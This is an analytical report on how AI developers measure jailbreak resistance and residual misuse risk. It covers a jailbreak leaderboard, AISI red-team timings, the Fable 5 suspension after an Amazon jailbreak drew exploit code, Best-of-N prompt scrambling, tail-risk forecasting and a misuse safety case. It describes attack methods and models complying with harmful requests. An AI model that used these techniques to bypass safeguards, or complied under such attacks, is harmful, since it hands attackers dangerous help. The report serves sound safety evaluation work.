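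The team collected 67 known techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, along with a few of its own. Some carry the harmful request, while others add to it or change its form. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have taken too many resources, so the team used three stages. Each combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests per domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tested those that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain and applied the 75% threshold there.

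| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (1,000 tried) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (500 tried) | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Both searches did best on the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The dollar figures therefore apply to an unskilled attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. A skilled attacker with that software would spend less, and someone who had to build it first would spend more.

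FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by claiming that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. According to the technical report, $58 was enough for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and even the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement gives a cost of $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest domain.

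That zero for biology may partly reflect errors by the automated judge. Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 600 replies and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied to every technique, a jailbreak would need to succeed about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average. The error rates must vary between techniques, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the counts are probably too low, and they are least reliable in biology. The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is also uncertain, because attacks on them rarely succeeded, leaving few real successes to check.

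Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, which they describe as a minimal standard that any leading model should withstand. A model that fails lacks defences its competitors already use, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure, according to the announcement. Franco's adaptive tree search did get harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5% of its goals, though that doesn't mean any of its prompts is universal. The leaderboard measures whether a system complies, not whether the company would notice thousands of questions about nerve agents and close the account.

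Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent that July. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it by testing the models without their filters. Newer versions don't always improve. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's biology jailbreaks, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

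These differences matter because an attacker can choose among companies. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 next.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to get past them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, its team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. In a talk, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

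A 40-fold increase is large, especially since the testers were presumably improving too, but seven hours is still less than a working day. The comparison also covers only two models in one domain, and AISI stresses that protection varies between models and types of request.

Testing hours aren't directly comparable across evaluations. Anthropic's active testers averaged about 26 hours each without finding a universal jailbreak, more than three times as long as AISI needed to find one for the harder model it tested. The systems and the definitions of success differed, and AISI's team had been doing this work with the major companies for two years. New tools can also change how long it takes to find a jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

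Davies found that a model's scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to engineering investment. The leaderboard is consistent with this, showing a more than hundredfold difference in cost between rival companies' flagship models. If he is right, more capable models won't automatically have better safeguards, and a company that doesn't invest in safeguards will fall behind.

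### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak led to a leading model being withdrawn. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop the public from using those abilities.

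The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody had found a universal jailbreak. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 9 June Davies, of AISI, described "substantial progress" towards one. Within a few hours his team had a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days it sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task.

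On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, raising fears about national security, and that officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the release. The other company was Amazon, and the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* adds that Fable 5 had searched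 for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to block.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report from Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

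Anthropic says the safeguards covered such ordinary work because defenders routinely look for vulnerabilities to fix, while attackers look for the same vulnerabilities to break in. It therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique bypassed the safeguards only within this margin and did not give access to the abilities the margin is meant to protect.

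The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little new. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because a prompt that gets a model to do routine work may also get it to do something more serious. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government had reason to worry about what else the technique might do, since a complete bypass would have given anyone the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic mainly objected to the standard, arguing that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

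The two sides settled the matter with a patch, a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it shows that the patch worked but does not measure how the system would do against a new variation. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong".

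The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also relies on monitoring to catch attacks that get past the classifiers, and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate those attacks.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

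During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

| Criterion | Question | What raises the score |
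|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Output that speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many tasks or targets does it work? | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into an attack? | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | A technique that is already public |

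If the capability gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would get this rating. If there is some gain, the total score sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no quick fix is possible.

This scale distinguishes a jailbreak that saves an expert months of work from one that repeats a textbook, which an attack success rate does not. But the capability score depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been rated severe, but one that found it today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects it.

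This is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds, which a company needs to know when deciding which reported jailbreak to fix first. It is less suitable for judging how much danger the public faces. If the comparison includes what other models do when jailbroken, a poorly protected rival that became as capable as Fable 5 would lower the rating of every Fable 5 jailbreak, even though attackers would then have two ways to get the same help.

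## What a limited number of tests can say about residual risk

A severity rating applies to a jailbreak that somebody has already found. To judge residual risk, meaning the chance and severity of harm after safeguards are in place, a developer also has to estimate what its tests have missed. How well it can estimate this depends on how it chose the test prompts.

A search picks each prompt because it looks likely to cause a failure. When a tree search or GPT-Red succeeds, we learn that the failure exists and roughly how much effort it took to find, but not how often users will run into it. A sample draws prompts at random from a population, such as last month's conversations, and the share that cause failures estimates the failure rate for that whole population. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can mislead by finding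 failures too rare to come up in practice, or by missing others because it looks in the wrong place.

### No failures in a thousand tests

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent, randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. They call this the rule of three.

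If a chatbot has no failures in 1,000 random conversations, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In ten million similar conversations, that would be 30,000 failures. The true number might also be zero, since 0.3% is an upper limit and not an estimate. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure and a judge that catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles.

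Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should shift belief between two possible failure rates. Her example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. If the model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. When the lower rate is half the higher one, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher one is below about 1 in 70,000.

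The rule of three doesn't apply to attackers, because it requires the test prompts and the future prompts to come from the same population. Attackers change that population by dropping what fails, building on what works and sharing it with others. The rule also requires independent tests, and the prompts on a published list are far from independent, so a thousand rewordings of one trick count as far fewer than a thousand tests.

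The random search behind FAR.AI's leaderboard is an unusual case where the rule applies, within limits, because Timm and colleagues drew their 1,000 combinations from a defined set. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, but even with a perfect judge, up to 0.3% of the set, or some 300,000 combinations, could still be universal jailbreaks. The result puts no limit on how many jailbreaks might exist outside the set.

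For red teaming, Kaur suggests comparing how often a procedure succeeds against weak systems and against strong ones. For a hypothetical team that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, failure to break a new system is nine times as likely if the system is strong. If the team broke 90% of both kinds, its failure would provide no evidence that the system is strong. A tester's record therefore matters more than the number of prompts. By December 2025, AISI's red team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a failure by that team would be more informative than the failure of thousands of prompts from a public list.

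### Trying again with the same prompt

By the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a 0.1% chance per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. But this assumes that every attempt has the same chance, and an average failure rate of 0.1% can also come about in a different way:

| Chance of at least one failure | Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | A fixed 0.1% of prompts always fail |
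|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, sent once | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One random prompt, sent 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 random prompts, sent once each | 63% | 63% |

Resending a prompt helps an attacker only if the model sometimes refuses it and sometimes complies, like the model in the middle column. Against the other model, the attacker has to find one of the bad prompts, but that prompt will then work every time. A test that sends each prompt once can't distinguish the two models, however many prompts it includes. To tell them apart, the developer has to send the same prompts repeatedly.

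An experiment with an extremely simple attack showed that real models fall in between. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program to randomly alter 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, for instance by scrambling letters or changing capitals. The program sent up to 10,000 altered versions of each request and stopped at the first harmful answer. The researchers read every flagged answer themselves and counted it if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

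Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With 100 altered versions per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 versions on 78%. The attack's final success rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Attacking GPT-4o with 100 versions of each request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

When the team sent each successful prompt another 100 times, the prompts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They were therefore much less effective than a reliable jailbreak but much more effective than the average attempt. After 500 tries on each of three models, the altered prompts had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the repeated plain wording.

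Tries only add up in this way if they differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that the difference has to come from randomness in the prompt, the target or its defence. Sending a fixed prompt 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same response amounts to one try.

Hughes and colleagues tested models from 2024 and turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker could have done. Thousands of scrambled requests for the same dangerous information would also stand out to a company that monitors its accounts and bans attackers. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how a model responds to repeated attempts, but weaker evidence of what an outsider could get from a current product.

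### Predicting the next thousand tries

Hughes and colleagues noticed that success rates rose in a regular way. If ASR is the share of requests that have succeeded after N tries, the results roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

with a and b fitted to each model. When they fitted this curve to the first 1,000 tries and extended it to 10,000, the prediction for text attacks was off by 4.4 percentage points on average. It was consistently too low for models with high final rates.

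*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how such a curve can arise. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as the number of tries grows. Progress on the whole set is slower because the easy requests succeed early and only the hard ones remain. If enough requests have very small success rates, the average across the set follows a power law like the one above.

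*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* turns this into a forecasting method. It describes the spread of success rates across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that succeed is then approximately

1 − C · N⁻ᵅ

where C depends on α and β. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the paper uses in a simulation, the average success rate per try is 9.1%. After 100 tries, the attack should have succeeded on about 74% of requests, and after 1,000 on about 89%. If every request had the same 9.1% chance, the figure would already be above 99.9% after 100 tries. A developer who plugs an average into the simple formula can therefore greatly overestimate what persistence achieves.

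A ranking of attacks based on single tries can also change when each attack gets more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations of Hughes and colleagues started out behind a competing attack, ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the 15th try.

Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, and that an apparent speed-up at very large N may simply reflect the small datasets. In a set of 159 requests, once attacks have succeeded on all but a handful, the curve depends on those few. Extending a fitted curve tenfold has worked reasonably well, but that doesn't justify extending it a thousandfold.

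### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts only passes and failures, so it ignores how likely each query was to fail. A query with a one-in-a-hundred chance of drawing a harmful answer and one with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably both be refused when tested once. Jones and colleagues measure these chances, which they call elicitation probabilities, and use the largest ones to predict failures that the test was too small to show.

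Their forecast works as follows:

1. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful writes queries that ask how to make a dangerous substance. The team used ten chemicals and nine biological substances.
2. For each query, they find the probability p that the target gives a harmful answer. In most of the experiments, "harmful" meant one specific text, whose probability they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers.
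3. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. They extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

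For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for the most effective query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the most effective in 100,000. An attacker who found that last query would have a 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, chance of success on each try and could expect to succeed after about 60 tries, even though the test of 1,000 would almost certainly have shown no failures.

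To check the method, the team generated the larger sets of queries and compared the forecasts with the actual results. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten when the team used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

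The average error for the highest probability was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A developer can still use an estimate this rough as a warning that a failure is coming, but not to show that a model meets a precise limit.

The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets a single reply. With pᵢ for the elicitation probability of query i, this is

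1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which can be high even if no single query works reliably. The average error here was a factor of about 20 when the forecast started from 1,000 queries.

Scoring one text misses every other way of giving the same instructions. So in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team generated at least 100 answers per query and looked for a telltale keyword, though this is a crude measure of whether instructions are useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would succeed more than half the time.

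The method depends most on the assumption that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. All the queries for a substance came from one model with one instruction. If the real danger is a trick that this model never tries, such as a request in a rare language, the ten highest scores will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, and that the ten highest scores vary from one test set to another. They also never checked a forecast for a set more than 1,000 times larger than the test. A popular chatbot handles billions of queries, so forecasting its risk would require extrapolating much further.

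Measuring small probabilities by generating answers is expensive, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a shortcut. The researchers alter the target's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from that version and give each harmful answer y the weight

p(y) / q(y)

where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time.

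### A proof that some prompt will work

Tests can't establish that a failure is impossible, and there is a mathematical argument that for some models it never will be. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything, and training can make it tiny. A prompt s changes the weights. After the model has read it, the odds of the bad part to the good part are

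α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

so text that is much more typical of the bad part makes that part dominant. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence typical of P₋ adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. They then prove that there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋, where ε is the remaining gap.

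Because α appears inside a logarithm, suppressing a behaviour does little to lengthen the required prompt. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. If log 1/α is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of just over four sentences. Training that made the bad part a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, provided β stayed the same.

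Researchers tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Since nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, they trained a copy to write disagreeable statements and fed its sentences to the original. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, or about four if it had a system prompt telling it to behave well.

Any model can be written as a mixture, for instance by grouping the sources of its training text, but its parts need not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires that the bad part stay distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt gets, and that it behave badly after every possible prompt. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it reads hostile text might have no such part. The experiments support these assumptions for agreeableness and opinions on immigration, which are very different from helping with a nerve agent.

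The theorem also leaves out most of what makes an attack practical. It proves that a prompt exists, but an attacker has to find it without access to P₋. Wolf and colleagues respond that their trained copy was a good enough substitute, though they had access to Llama 2's weights when they made it. The proof covers only the model's next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and accurate answer. It also applies only to a model that reads the prompt directly, whereas a company can limit the prompt's length, filter hostile text or close the attacker's account.

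More surprisingly, they found that a user needs more text to make the model misbehave in a conversation than with a single prompt, because each well-behaved reply becomes part of the text the model reads and strengthens P₊. By contrast, refusals weakened in the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied. The same mechanism could explain this, because a harmful reply would strengthen P₋.

For a developer, the theorem is best taken as a warning that a behaviour can become very rare in ordinary use and still be easy to trigger deliberately. It doesn't give the residual risk of any actual product.

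### From evasion time to expected harm

Residual risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm, how long they persist, what they could do without the model, and how much damage they would cause. A safety case brings such evidence together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If a model is too weak to help with the harm in question, the developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. Once the model is capable enough to help, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low.

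In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through an argument of the second type for a hypothetical developer. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year.

The developer hires a red team to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests and records how many answers each member gets in a given time. The developer adds a time penalty whenever a member would have lost an account, rather than banning them, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The result is an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker needs to spend evading the safeguards to get r answers.

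The next step converts this time into harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R without the assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. The safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker could make r requests in time r/Q without safeguards, then

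p_safeguarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q )

so the attacker makes the same progress but needs longer to do it.

The following numbers are invented. Ten people make an attempt each year, and the safeguards double the time each step takes.

| | Without the assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people who give up after 1 month: chance of success each | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
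| 2 people who give up after 6 months: chance of success each | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.028 | 0.18 | 0.056 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.152 successes a year, while the safeguarded one adds 0.028, or about one every 36 years. The safeguards remove more than 80% of the added risk even though everyone can get past them eventually. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on D, which no test of the model can measure.

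If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) drops to nearly zero and the added risk in the example rises more than fivefold. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, with a red team that also looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is about to cross the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still had to do the rest of their project. That figure depends on the example's settings.

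They call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that attempts are independent, that their number stays fixed, and that the assistant saves only time. They accept that some assumptions are false and propose choosing values that overstate the risk. But if the developer does this for every value, the model will raise false alarms and lead to needless restrictions.

Red teaming supplies only one of the main inputs to the risk estimate, the evasion time. The number of attempts, people's patience and the damage come from experts' judgement, and an error in any of them causes an error in the estimate. If there are 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the added risk doubles, however carefully the developer measured the evasion time. Experts also have to support the claim that novices are the only group the assistant makes significantly more dangerous.

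The comparison "without the assistant" has the same weakness as Anthropic's severity scale. Clymer and colleagues define it as a world in which the developer releases no assistant, but attackers in that world might still use a rival's poorly protected assistant, which makes the risk added by the developer's own assistant look small.

The argument works best for slow projects that need many answers, because each additional answer takes the attacker more time and the developer has a chance to react. Clymer and colleagues do not settle how to handle harm that takes only a few requests or a few days. An attacker who needed just one piece of working malicious code could finish long before a one-month deadline for repairs.
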